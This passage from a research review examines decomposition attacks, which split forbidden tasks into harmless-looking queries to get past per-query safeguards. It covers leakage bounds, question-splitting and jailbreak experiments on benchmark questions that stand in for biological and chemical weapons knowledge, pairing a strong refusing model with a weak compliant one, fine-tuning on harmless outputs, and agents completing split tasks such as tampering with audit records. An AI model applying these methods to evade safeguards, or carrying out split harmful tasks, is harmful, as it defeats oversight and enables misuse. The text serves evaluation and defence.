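$$U \le \varepsilon + \inf\,(H + G).$$

$H$ is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the forbidden question would still be about the user's question. $G$ is how much an attacker learns about permitted conclusions from the model's answer. The symbol $\inf$ means that the provider takes the smallest value of $H + G$ over all forbidden questions and all the attackers it has considered.

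A delivery driver bringing tables to the party needs to know which hall it is in, just as Tom does. The answer to Tom's question also answers the driver's, so $H$ is zero. If all four halls count as forbidden answers, there are no permitted conclusions and $G$ is zero too. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the driver can learn at most 0.05 nats from an answer under any safeguard that meets the standard, although a straight reply would give him $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

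A choir may instead want to know which hall has the best acoustics. If the party's location has no bearing on the acoustics, $H$ is as large as the choir's whole uncertainty, so the limit does not restrict what the choir can learn. If the provider applied randomised response to every query, it would still leave 96% of the choir's questions unanswered, but another safeguard might let the provider answer them all.

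Glukhov and colleagues conclude that defences against inferential adversaries inevitably sacrifice usefulness. This is true for users like the driver, whose questions overlap with the attacker's, but the theorem does not show that other users must lose usefulness too. How much usefulness a provider has to give up depends on how many of its users are like the driver. That number is unknown, and it also determines how widely the necessary-piece exception applies.

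The 2024 results also change the strong claim. A safeguard that judges each query alone can limit what an attacker learns from many queries, as long as it answers rarely enough. Answering rarely makes the model less useful, and how much less depends on several quantities that a provider would have to know.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The formulas need a list of forbidden answers. Tom's case has four. For their experiment, Glukhov and colleagues drew the list from multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. The subject experts had not considered the questions and answers explicitly dangerous knowledge, so the researchers kept those that existing filters rated as unsafe. This was a reasonable way to build a test, but it meant that their forbidden set came from the kind of filter they were criticising.

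The leakage measure is harder to apply to an open-ended request. If the forbidden question asks for a harmful program, Glukhov and colleagues let $A$ be the set of all texts that contain such a program. Deciding whether a text belongs to $A$ requires determining what a program does, and they argued in 2023 that no algorithm can do this for every program. The leakage measure moves this problem into the definition of $A$ without solving it.

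The provider also has to know what attackers believe before they start. An answer that makes Tom 90% sure leaks 1.15 nats if he started out 25% sure. If he started at one in a million, it leaks about 12.3 nats, and the provider in the earlier example could answer only 0.4% of the time. The leakage grows without limit as the starting belief approaches zero, so the provider must decide which attackers to leave out of its calculation. It has little information to base that decision on. Researchers can read a software attacker's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question from its output probabilities, but not a person's.

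The calculation also depends on the question whose answer would leak the most, which will often be the forbidden question itself. If an ordinary filter reliably refused that question and close variants of it, and the most revealing remaining answer leaked only 0.1 nats, the model in the example could answer half the time instead of 4% of the time. The provider would need good evidence for the 0.1 figure, because one overlooked question that leaked more would break the guarantee.

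The average creates a subtler problem. Suppose the party is in one of a hotel's 100 rooms, ten on each of ten floors, and Tom thinks each room equally likely. If he learns only the floor, his belief in the right room rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and the leakage is 0.23 nats. Learning only the room's position on its floor leaks the same amount. If he learns both, he is certain of the room, and the leakage is 4.61 nats, ten times the sum of the two separate leakages. Yet the dependence term is zero, because the room determines both facts.

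The proof of the $k$-query limit avoids this problem by treating the attacker's beliefs and the model's answers as one joint probability distribution. In effect, it averages over everything Tom thinks could happen. He gives the right room a 1% chance, so the expected leakage about that room is 0.023 nats from either fact and 0.046, the sum, from both. But a model with the correct information will give answers that point to the true room, whatever odds Tom gave it. The provider cares most about the case where the attacker is told the truth, and there several answers together can leak much more than the sum of what each leaks separately. The 4% figure therefore illustrates the scale of the drawback, but a provider could not rely on it as a safe setting.

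Finally, the guarantee covers only $k$ queries. Suppose Tom keeps asking the one question whose answer would make him 90% sure. With $t$ at 4.3%, he has about a 36% chance of getting at least one answer in ten tries, and about a 99% chance in 100. With randomised response, the provider doesn't need to record what anybody has asked, but it still has to count how often each person asks. That becomes difficult when one person can use several accounts that the provider cannot link.

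## Question-answering experiments

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues tested their attack by measuring how much information a target model's permitted answers leaked to an attacking model. Two later experiments used the same procedure of splitting a question, asking the parts and combining the answers, but against newer models.

### Leakage past a filter

The test used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Llama Guard, a small open classifier, had rated these questions unsafe. It also filtered the inputs and outputs of the target model, Llama-3.1-70B, so an attacker who asked any of the questions directly would trigger the filter.

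Two small models served as attackers, Mistral-7B, which has no safety training, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has some. Each wrote three subquestions, used the answers to write three more, and then answered the original question. The team skipped questions if the attacker was already almost certain of an answer. For comparison, the same two models ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak in which the attacker repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get a prohibited answer.

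| Attacker | Method | Biology leakage (nats) | Chemistry leakage (nats) | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Decomposition | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decomposition | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

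An average of 0.95 nats is large, since going from 25% belief in the right option to certainty is a gain of 1.39 nats. But much of the total could come from a few questions where the attacker initially gave the right option a very low probability.

Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, but one of the differences could easily be due to chance. With Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker, the p-values were 0.0055 for biology and 0.0004 for chemistry. With Mistral-7B, they were 0.034 for biology and 0.317 for chemistry. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in that last comparison would appear about one time in three.

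The flag figures are average counts per attack, and an attack typically had six exchanges. On biology questions, Mistral-7B's subquestions triggered a filter about once in three attacks, and Llama-3.1-8B's about once in 33. PAIR triggered the filters more often, but still not very often, so Glukhov and colleagues suspect that it leaked less because a jailbreak prompt has to get the whole question past the filter and still draw a clear answer, while a decomposition attack can learn something from every exchange.

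This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The target and the filters were open models from 2024, and the added filter did most of the blocking. Brown and colleagues later found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker could have got those answers from Claude by asking directly.

### Building questions worth splitting

Brown and colleagues wanted questions that an attacker could neither answer alone nor get answered by asking a model directly. To build their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD; 2025, revised 2026), they had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, then applied three selection rules.

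- Strong models that do not refuse must be able to answer the question. The test was whether DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same option. Without this rule, an attack might fail because nobody knew the answer.
- A strong model with safety training must refuse it. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet filled this role. If they would answer, the attacker has no reason to split the question.
- Weak models must get it wrong. The researchers kept a question if Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, taken together, failed in at least four runs out of five. If a weak model can answer, the strong one has no uplift to give.

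Of the candidate questions, 4,042 met the first condition, 1,227 of those also met the second, and 50, all in biology, met all three. The main text gives the starting number as 4,800, but the rounds described in the appendix add up to 7,500. The same process produced 15 questions on cybersecurity, but none when the team started from difficult mathematics problems or standard jailbreak requests.

No expert checked the answers, so a "correct" answer is one on which three models agreed. Under the third rule, if the three strong models shared a mistake, a weak model that chose the right option would count as having failed, making the faulty question more likely to stay in. Some evidence suggests that the answers are mostly sound. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on the BSD biology questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general ability in biology, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's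 own biology questions.

### Scores with and without splitting

In the main test, the attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, and each attack could call the target 12 times per question. A refusal counted as a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of the 50 biology questions answered correctly. For each target, it lists the most successful of the four jailbreaks the team tried.

| Target | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
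|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 |

GPT-5 is the most informative case because decomposition worked on it even though it resisted the jailbreaks far better than the other targets did. It also answered almost none of the questions directly, although the researchers had not used it to select them. On the other six targets, the best of the four jailbreaks did at least slightly better than decomposition, but choosing the best one after the fact favours the jailbreaks. Training the decomposer beforehand raised the GPT-5 score to 50.6% and put decomposition ahead on o3 and GPT-4o too. Decomposition therefore seems most useful against models that are hard to jailbreak,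 which matters more as companies get better at stopping jailbreaks.

The rise from 1.3% to 45.3% overstates what the attacker gained. An attacker who gets a refusal can still guess, and guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, roughly what Qwen2.5-7B scores alone. Under Brown and colleagues' definition of uplift, GPT-5 therefore contributed about 20 percentage points. Part of that may come from the procedure itself, since Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it answered its own subquestions without a strong model. The remaining 12 to 18 points probably came from GPT-5's knowledge.

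These figures are also less precise than they look, because they come from only 50 questions. The published margins are mostly two or three points and appear to reflect repeated runs on the same questions. A different set of 50 could easily move a score near 50% by seven points.

The benefit of splitting questions depends heavily on the attacker's own model. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with much larger open models in place of Qwen2.5-7B and six subquestions per question. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5, but gained 12 points with Gemini 2.5. (A Qwen3 model had helped to set the answer key, which may have inflated Qwen3-235B's solo score.) Llama-3.1-405B improved from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but its solo score was low partly because it refused some of the questions. An attacker who removed its refusal training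 would probably gain less from GPT-5. The danger from splitting questions therefore depends on how far the best guarded model is ahead of the best model that anybody can download and run without safeguards.

### More pieces, and when splitting hurts

With Mixtral-8x22B as the attacker and GPT-4.1 as the target, accuracy on the BSD questions rose with the number of subquestions. The baseline in that test was a target that gave no answer, which is somewhat artificial because GPT-4.1 had written the questions and helped to set the answers.

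To check whether the attack's gains came simply from spending more computation on each question, the researchers split ordinary WMDP questions, which the target was willing to answer. The attack scored worse on these than asking directly. A weak model had to choose what to ask and then interpret the replies, and it lost information at both steps. An attacker accepts this loss to avoid a refusal.

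This also partly explains why the gains were smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. The targets refused far fewer of the cybersecurity questions, so asking directly already worked fairly often. But there were only 15 of these questions, so each accounts for nearly seven percentage points, and the results are weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

### From a right answer to a harmful act

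Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and the score doesn't depend on how persuasive the reasoning behind an answer is. They are therefore useful for comparing targets or safeguards, but much less useful for estimating harm.

The answer options help the attacker. If Tom has a list of four halls, he can ask the clerk about each one in turn, without first having to find out which halls exist. At least one of the sample splits that Brown and colleagues published works this way, with each subquestion about a different answer option. The researchers also supplied the question, whereas a real attacker would have to know that it was worth asking.

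A project usually needs many right answers. If it depends on ten facts and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all ten is about one in 1,000. With a 90% chance for each, it is about one in three. Attackers can sometimes notice a mistake and try again, so this calculation underestimates their chances, but an attacker who scores 45% on separate questions would still have far less than a 45% chance of completing a project.

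The test may underestimate attackers in other ways. A capable person would probably write better subquestions than a small model from 2024, and would not have to stop after 12. I don't expect these errors to cancel out exactly, and nobody has measured them.

### Whether larger targets give attackers more

The BSD results raise the question of whether the attack gets stronger as target models improve. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a theorem and two experiments. It also presents a defence that searches for related queries across sessions.

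The theorem compares two probabilities. $R$ is the chance that an attacker who combines $k$ answers from the target ends up with a forbidden result. $R^*$ is the same chance if the answers came from an ideal model, one that had learned the patterns in its training text perfectly. The excess loss, $\Delta$, measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal model's, on average. If it is the same for every subquestion, then

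$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}.$$

In the proof, the differences add up to $k\Delta$ because the target answers each subquestion separately. Combining the answers cannot increase this total, because the attacker applies the same procedure to both sets. Pinsker's inequality then converts the total into a limit on how much the two probabilities can differ.

With five subquestions and an excess loss of 0.02, the limit is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.02 / 2}$, or about 0.22. If $R^*$ is 0.60, the real risk is between 0.38 and 0.82. If a larger model reduces the excess loss to 0.005, the limit falls to about 0.11 and the risk must be between 0.49 and 0.71. Risk would therefore have risen with scale if the small model's risk was 0.40, and fallen if it was 0.80. Liao and colleagues say that the theorem does not show that risk must rise with scale. It also gives no reason to expect a high risk if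 the training text lacks the necessary ingredients.

The limit is probably too loose to be useful in practice. $\Delta$ applies to whole answers, while researchers usually quote loss per token, the word or fragment of a word that a model writes at each step. An excess loss of 0.02 per token over a 100-token answer gives a $\Delta$ of 2 and a limit of 2.24. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a limit that high rules nothing out. Refusal training complicates matters further because it deliberately moves a model away from the patterns in its training text.

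In the first experiment, the researchers took 100 how-to instructions from the website WikiHow, broke them into separate facts, and added only the facts to a training corpus. They then trained small models of different widths. The wider models assigned the withheld instructions a higher probability, which would be expected if they were better at combining scattered facts. But wider models tend to predict all text better, so interpreting the result depends on the control group, which the paper describes in two ways that are hard to reconcile.

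### Six hundred goals and eight targets

The second experiment used 600 harmful goals, 50 from each of 12 areas that ranged from cheating in exams to biological weapons. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without refusal training split every goal into five neutrally worded questions and later combined the target's answers. Only the target changed between runs. Four other models, acting as judges, compared the final answers from two targets without knowing which was which and chose the one that gave more practical help. A target won if at least three judges preferred its answer.

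In both families of open models, the larger versions tended to win. The judges also scored each final answer from 0 to 1 in a separate test, and the order was the same. The table shows these scores and how often each target refused the subquestions.

| Target | Refused outright | Refused in part | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.845 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.940 |
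| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 0.961 |
| Gemma3-1B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 0.915 |
| Gemma3-12B | 3.2% | 11.2% | 0.950 |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 0.955 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 0.980 |

Comparing models within a family isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies, but models in the same family can also differ in their later training, so size may not be the only cause.

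Refusals hindered the attack less than their number might suggest. DeepSeek-Chat often refused outright, which left the attacker with nothing to use, and it did worse than the larger Qwen and Gemma models in the paired comparisons. GPT-5.2 gave more partial refusals than any other target and still had the highest score. In a partial refusal, the model declines the harmful purpose but supplies information for a legitimate one. A baker might tell Maria that he won't help with a surprise party, then explain how large a cake thirty people need and how long it keeps, which is all she needed to know. Liao and colleagues regard partial refusals as a critical weakness, and it is plausible that they help the attacker. But GPT-5.2 also answered 79% of the subquestions without any refusal, and the experiment did not measure separately how much the full answers and the partial refusals each helped.

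### What the model judges measured

The 0-to-1 score depends on whether the final answer is a refusal, how convincing it is and how specific it is, but not on whether it is correct. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model by current standards, scored 0.845, which suggests the judges gave a lot of credit for fluent and detailed text. Every judge gave the maximum score to more than two-thirds of the answers, so the score also does little to distinguish the better models from one another.

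The paired comparisons avoid that ceiling, but the judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, all four chose the same winner for only 123 of the 600 goals. Three of the four agreed on another 362, and the remaining 115 had no winner. Corrected for chance, agreement on this pair was close to zero. Agreement was higher for most other pairs, including those between the smallest and largest Gemma models.

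A more basic problem is that the study had no baseline for uplift. The researchers did not report how well the 14-billion-parameter attacker would have done without a target, or how the targets would have responded to the original requests. The attacker was instructed to use only the answers it received, but it may still have drawn on its own knowledge. The paired results are therefore reasonable evidence that larger models give answers that are more useful to other models in this procedure. They do not show how much more harm anyone could do, and Liao and colleagues say experts would need to review the outputs before the scores could support such a claim.

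## Experiments that combine several models

In the question-answering tests, the attacker's own model wrote subquestions and interpreted the answers. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attacks in which that model also does the objectionable part of the work. A strong model may refuse a harmful task, while a weak one may try it but not be good enough. An attacker with access to both can give the difficult, harmless work to the strong model and the easy, harmful work to the weak one.

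Maria could do the same with people. The baker makes excellent cakes but won't write "Surprise, Tom!" on one. Maria's cousin Leo can't bake, but he will write anything on a cake. Maria orders a plain cake and has Leo ice the message, so she no longer has to do it herself.

### Splitting by hand and by machine

Jones and colleagues use the term "manual decomposition" for cases where a person works out how to divide the task. They tested this on code with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model wrote an ordinary program, and the weak model edited it to add the flaw. They also tested it on nude images, where a strong image model drew the scene with clothed people and a weaker one altered the picture. The person has to find the division only once, because the same two steps work for every task of that type.

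Other tasks have no obvious division, so Jones and colleagues also tested automated decomposition. The weak model writes three harmless problems that resemble the real task, and the strong model solves them. The weak model then attempts the real task, using the three solutions as examples. Leo could learn lettering this way. He orders three cakes from the baker that he won't serve at the party, saying "Happy birthday, Anna!", "Congratulations, Ravi!" and "Good luck, Sofia!", and copies their style when he ices Tom's.

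In automated decomposition, the strong model's answers need not be pieces of the finished product, unlike the parts in the mosaic argument. This makes it harder for a provider to protect itself by withholding one necessary piece, because the weak model can learn from almost any similar example. But the method only works if the weak model can apply the examples to a new problem.

### Success rates alone and in pairs

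The strong model was Claude 3 Opus in the text experiments below and DALL-E 3 in the image experiments. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The researchers also had single models do every step, to check whether splitting a task helps without a second model. The "alone" columns give the better result from either this method or a single direct request.

| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Pair |
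|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Nude images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 |
| Nude images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
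| Nude images, yoga poses | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 54.0 |

The result is clearest for Llama 2 70B, which almost never succeeded alone, even when it split the task. Nearly all of its 43% success rate with Claude therefore depends on Claude's contribution. The two Mistral models wrote flawed code about a quarter of the time on their own. Claude raised Mistral 7B's rate by 25 percentage points but Mixtral's by only six, which could be chance. Mixtral's gain on hacking scripts, where the tasks were split automatically, is more convincing, though it was only from 14 successes to 28 in 130 tasks.

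Jones and colleagues conclude that the risk grows as either model improves. Their data show this tendency, with exceptions. On the flawed-code task, Llama 2 70B did about as well with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family, as with Opus, the largest. Llama 2 13B did worse with Opus than the smaller Llama 2 7B did.

The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether the code worked, and some of them admit that they struggled to judge it without such help. The image results are more reliable because the researchers labelled the pictures by hand, in shuffled order and without knowing how each was made. In a fourth experiment, on tweets meant to turn people against a politician, the pair of models did better than either model alone. This is the weakest evidence because GPT-4 simulated the people's reactions.

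All of these models are old. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, dates Llama 2 to July 2023 and the version of Mistral 7B in these tests to December 2023. Claude 3 came out in early 2024. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what a current pair could do, but the reason for the gains still applies wherever one model is more capable and another refuses less often.

### What release tests can miss

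In the 2025 machine learning conference version of their paper, Jones and colleagues define a model as safe for a task if it fails to accomplish the task by itself. They chose this definition because it matches how developers traditionally test models before release. Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus would each come close to passing such a test on flawed code, but together they completed 43% of the tasks.

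They also considered calling a model safe if it always refuses to produce malicious outputs. That would make a simple spell-checker unsafe, since it will correct harmful text. It would also make a strong new model safe even if its harmless answers enabled serious harm when combined with an open model, which anyone can download.

A developer could instead measure uplift by comparing an attacker who has only the best open models with one who also has the new model. Testing the new model with every other model would be impractical, but a few of the strongest open ones would cover much of the risk. The measured uplift can change after release, because an open model released later may have the skill that earlier ones lacked. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing for as long as a model is available.

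The strong model's provider cannot easily detect the attack while it is under way, because the provider's records contain only a request for an ordinary program and the weak model runs on the attacker's own computer. Jones and colleagues suggest that websites could scan what people upload, for example to find flawed code on GitHub, where programmers share their work, but this would not help against an attacker who uses the result privately.

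### Training on harmless answers

In automated decomposition, the weak model needs new examples from the strong model for each task. An attacker can also use harmless answers to improve the weak model permanently by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a strong model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They excluded chemicals that a model had rated as too useful for weapons, so that any improvement would come from harmless material. They then tested the open models on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

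They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training closed. If $W$ is the weak model's score before training, $F$ its score afterwards and $S$ the strong model's score without safeguards, then

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{F - W}{S - W}.$$

If the weak model scored 2, the strong model 4 and the trained model 3, the training would have closed half the gap. Training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 39% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 25% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four open models.

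This method exploits the same weakness in per-query safeguards as a decomposition attack, though it is not strictly one, because nobody splits the forbidden task or combines the answers into a finished product. The attacker also no longer needs the strong model once the training is over, so the provider gains nothing by closing the account at that point.

A language model scored each answer by comparing it with reference answers, one stage at a time. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time about which of two answers was better, but it detected only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had planted. One mistake can ruin a chemical procedure, so an open model that closes 39% of the gap may still produce instructions that don't work. The strong model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was also well short of expert level. On harmless tasks based on a chemistry journal, it scored 2.6, compared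 with 4.6 for the published procedures and 0.8 for Llama.

The same Llama model improved considerably when the answers came from Claude 4 Opus, a stronger model, closing 71% of the gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may still have been far behind Claude 4 Opus itself.

When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on harmful answers, it closed 51% of the gap, compared with 34% for a similar set of harmless answers. Safeguards that limited the attacker to harmless answers therefore removed about a third of the benefit, but the attacker could gain more than that by switching to the newer model.

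They also tried a demonstration system guarded by Anthropic's classifiers. It refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions, which stopped that version of the attack, but few chemists would accept a system that refused so many harmless questions. With a different set of harmless questions, the guarded system produced about the same improvement as an unguarded model had. Answers from sciences further from the dangerous field closed only 7% to 17% of the gap, so a provider might not have to restrict all of science. It would have to restrict a field close to the dangerous one, which would mostly affect the people who work in that field.

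### Whether a textbook would do

The strong model's answers gave the open models something they could not get from free chemistry textbooks. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the same open models on excerpts from such textbooks, and the models improved little or got worse, even though the excerpts contained more text than the strong model's answers (14 million tokens compared with 9.7 million). Training an open model on its own answers did not help much either. These results address part of the objection that an attacker might find harmless pieces in a library or with a search engine.

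The experiment has limits. The textbooks covered school and undergraduate chemistry, and more advanced public sources might have helped more. The textbook training data was also mostly continuous prose, while the strong model's text was in the form of answers to questions, which is closer to the test format. And what a model learns from a textbook is poor evidence of what a person could learn from one.

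Jones and colleagues compared their pairs only with single models, and never gave the weak model a search engine. This is a real gap in the evidence for automated decomposition, since public websites contain many worked examples of ordinary programming problems. The gap matters less for manual decomposition, because there the strong model writes the specific program the attacker requests. A search engine may find a similar program, but the attacker would still have to adapt it.

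### How soon open models catch up

A different objection is that the strong model soon becomes unnecessary, because open models keep improving and an attacker who waits may be able to do the whole task with one of them. The length of the wait depends on which measure is used.

Epoch AI compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Between January and May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through their developers. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up when the data can't clearly separate its score from the closed model's. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026)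 estimated that on 3 December 2026 the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

Open models may lag further behind in skills that matter to attackers. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated the lag in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The lag is probably longer on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 could not complete the most difficult stages of a test of software exploits, even though its safeguards did not block it. AISI warns against applying its results to other fields, so they do not show how far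 behind open models are in chemistry or biology.

These figures make the objection a strong one against older experiments. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, GPT-5 refused direct questions more often than any other target. It scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. An attacker today could therefore start with an open model about as capable overall as GPT-5. Brown and colleagues had already found that one large open model gained nothing from GPT-5's help.

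For any one task, splitting may matter for only a limited time. Suppose that closed models can first do the difficult part in January and open models can do the whole task by July. Splitting is useful to the attacker only between those dates, because before January no model is good enough and after July an open model can do the whole task. Even a perfect defence against splitting would therefore delay that attacker by about six months. AISI regards this period as time for defenders to prepare, for instance by fixing weaknesses in their software. As long as closed models stay ahead, attackers will still need them for newer and harder tasks.

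Open models may also be catching up partly by learning from closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers have made much of their progress through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Several leading Chinese companies deny it. The article suggests that tighter controls on distillation and computer chips could increase the lag to about nine months. If so, better protection of closed models' answers would give defenders more time, but it would also give attackers a reason to split tasks for longer.

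## Experiments with agents that carry out split tasks

In the experiments so far, the target model returned text or pictures, and the attacker still had to turn them into a finished product. An agent can use software tools to edit files, change a database or send messages. The pieces of a split task are then actions, and the harm can be complete as soon as the agent carries out the last one.

Suppose Maria has an assistant of this kind. In separate conversations, she asks it to order the cake, book the hall, buy Tom's cinema tickets and send the invitations. Together these actions arrange a party, and nobody has to assemble anything afterwards because the orders are already in the suppliers' systems and the invitations are in her colleagues' inboxes.

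### Pieces that outlast the conversation

*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) uses "persistent system state" for whatever can outlast an agent's session, such as saved memories, workspace files, and records in databases and connected applications. One session can affect a later one only if it leaves behind something that the later session reads. Some agents read such material automatically. OpenClaw, an agent that *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) examines, loads its persistent files at the start of every session and rewrites them as it works.

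When an agent's results are saved across sessions, the model's provider may see only unconnected sessions, while the owner of the files and services has all the results in one place. An employer whose systems are being misused could inspect those results, but this does not help if the attacker owns the computer.

It also gives researchers a more definite outcome to score. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark in which a user pressures an agent over several turns, counts a failure when the workspace reaches an unsafe state specified in advance. Fluent writing earns no credit in a check of whether a record has changed, unlike with the model judges in Liao and colleagues' experiment.

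### Whole tasks and split tasks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* scores agents in a similar way. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a test environment with a database, a code repository, cloud storage and a chat system. Nearly half of the tasks involve tampering with audit records or financial crime. The researchers wrote 101 templates by hand, each a diagram of steps that depend on one another, and filled them in with individually neutral actions. GPT-4o then wrote the task descriptions and, in a separate stage, split each task into three to nine subtasks, averaging six.

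The three guard models checked the 1,522 subtasks one at a time. Each labelled about 97% of them benign and flagged between 41 and 53. Even if every flagged subtask belonged to a different task, a given guard would have flagged nothing in about four tasks in five.

The researchers gave seven agents each task both as a single request and as a series of subtasks in order. They cleared the conversation after each subtask, as if the requests had come from different accounts, so only changes to the environment carried over. A task counted as complete if it passed all its checks. About three-quarters of the checks were fixed rules, and GPT-4o judged the rest. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks. For split tasks, "refused" means the agent declined at least one subtask.

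| Agent | Whole: completed | Whole: refused | Split: completed | Split: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 88.3 | 68.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 90.4 | 68.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 92.9 | 64.4 | 9.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.8 | 89.7 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 93.7 | 48.2 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 42.7 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7 | 23.9 | 32.0 | 1.8 |

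Six of the seven agents almost never completed a task given to them whole, but completed between 43% and 68% of the split tasks. These differences are far too large to be due to chance, although the researchers ran the four largest agents only once.

The newest and most capable agents were not the most useful to the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused split tasks more often than the others, but this explains only part of their lower scores. If Opus 5 had completed every split task it refused, it would still have reached only 57%. The researchers read the agents' work and attributed the failures to overthinking. Liao and colleagues' finding that larger targets tend to give attackers better answers does not apply straightforwardly to agents.

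### What the plan contributed

Splitting the tasks gave the attacker in this experiment a ready-made plan as well as fewer refusals. The plan's effect is easiest to see with Qwen3-Coder-30B, which refused few of the whole tasks. It completed about 21% of the whole tasks it did not refuse and about 33% of the split ones, so splitting seems to have made the work easier too. In the question-answering tests, by contrast, splitting lowered the score on questions the target would have answered whole, possibly because a small model wrote the subquestions, while GPT-4o wrote the subtasks in this experiment.

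GPT-4o also had a description of the environment, with the names of files, database tables and employees. An insider might have this information, but an outsider would first have to find it.

To check that the tasks needed a capable agent, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusal training removed. It completed none of them, though it never refused. This shows that an attacker with only this model couldn't complete the tasks, but the model is a low baseline for measuring uplift. GLM-5.3, an open model, completed 53% of the split tasks. An attacker could remove its refusal training and give it the whole tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how many it would complete, or therefore how much a guarded agent would add.

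### Tasks built to come apart

DecompBench contains only tasks designed to be split. This is reasonable, because a benchmark full of tasks with no clean split would mostly measure how badly the splitting had gone. But a completion rate of 68% therefore applies only to harmful tasks that split cleanly, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many harmful tasks do. It leaves out tasks in which the difficult part is also the incriminating part, where a per-query safeguard has the best chance of working.

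The researchers also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark from *Unsafer in Many Turns*. The benchmark turns harmful tasks written as single requests into sequences.

| Agent | DecompBench: gain from splitting | MT-AgentRisk: gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 68 points | 16 points |
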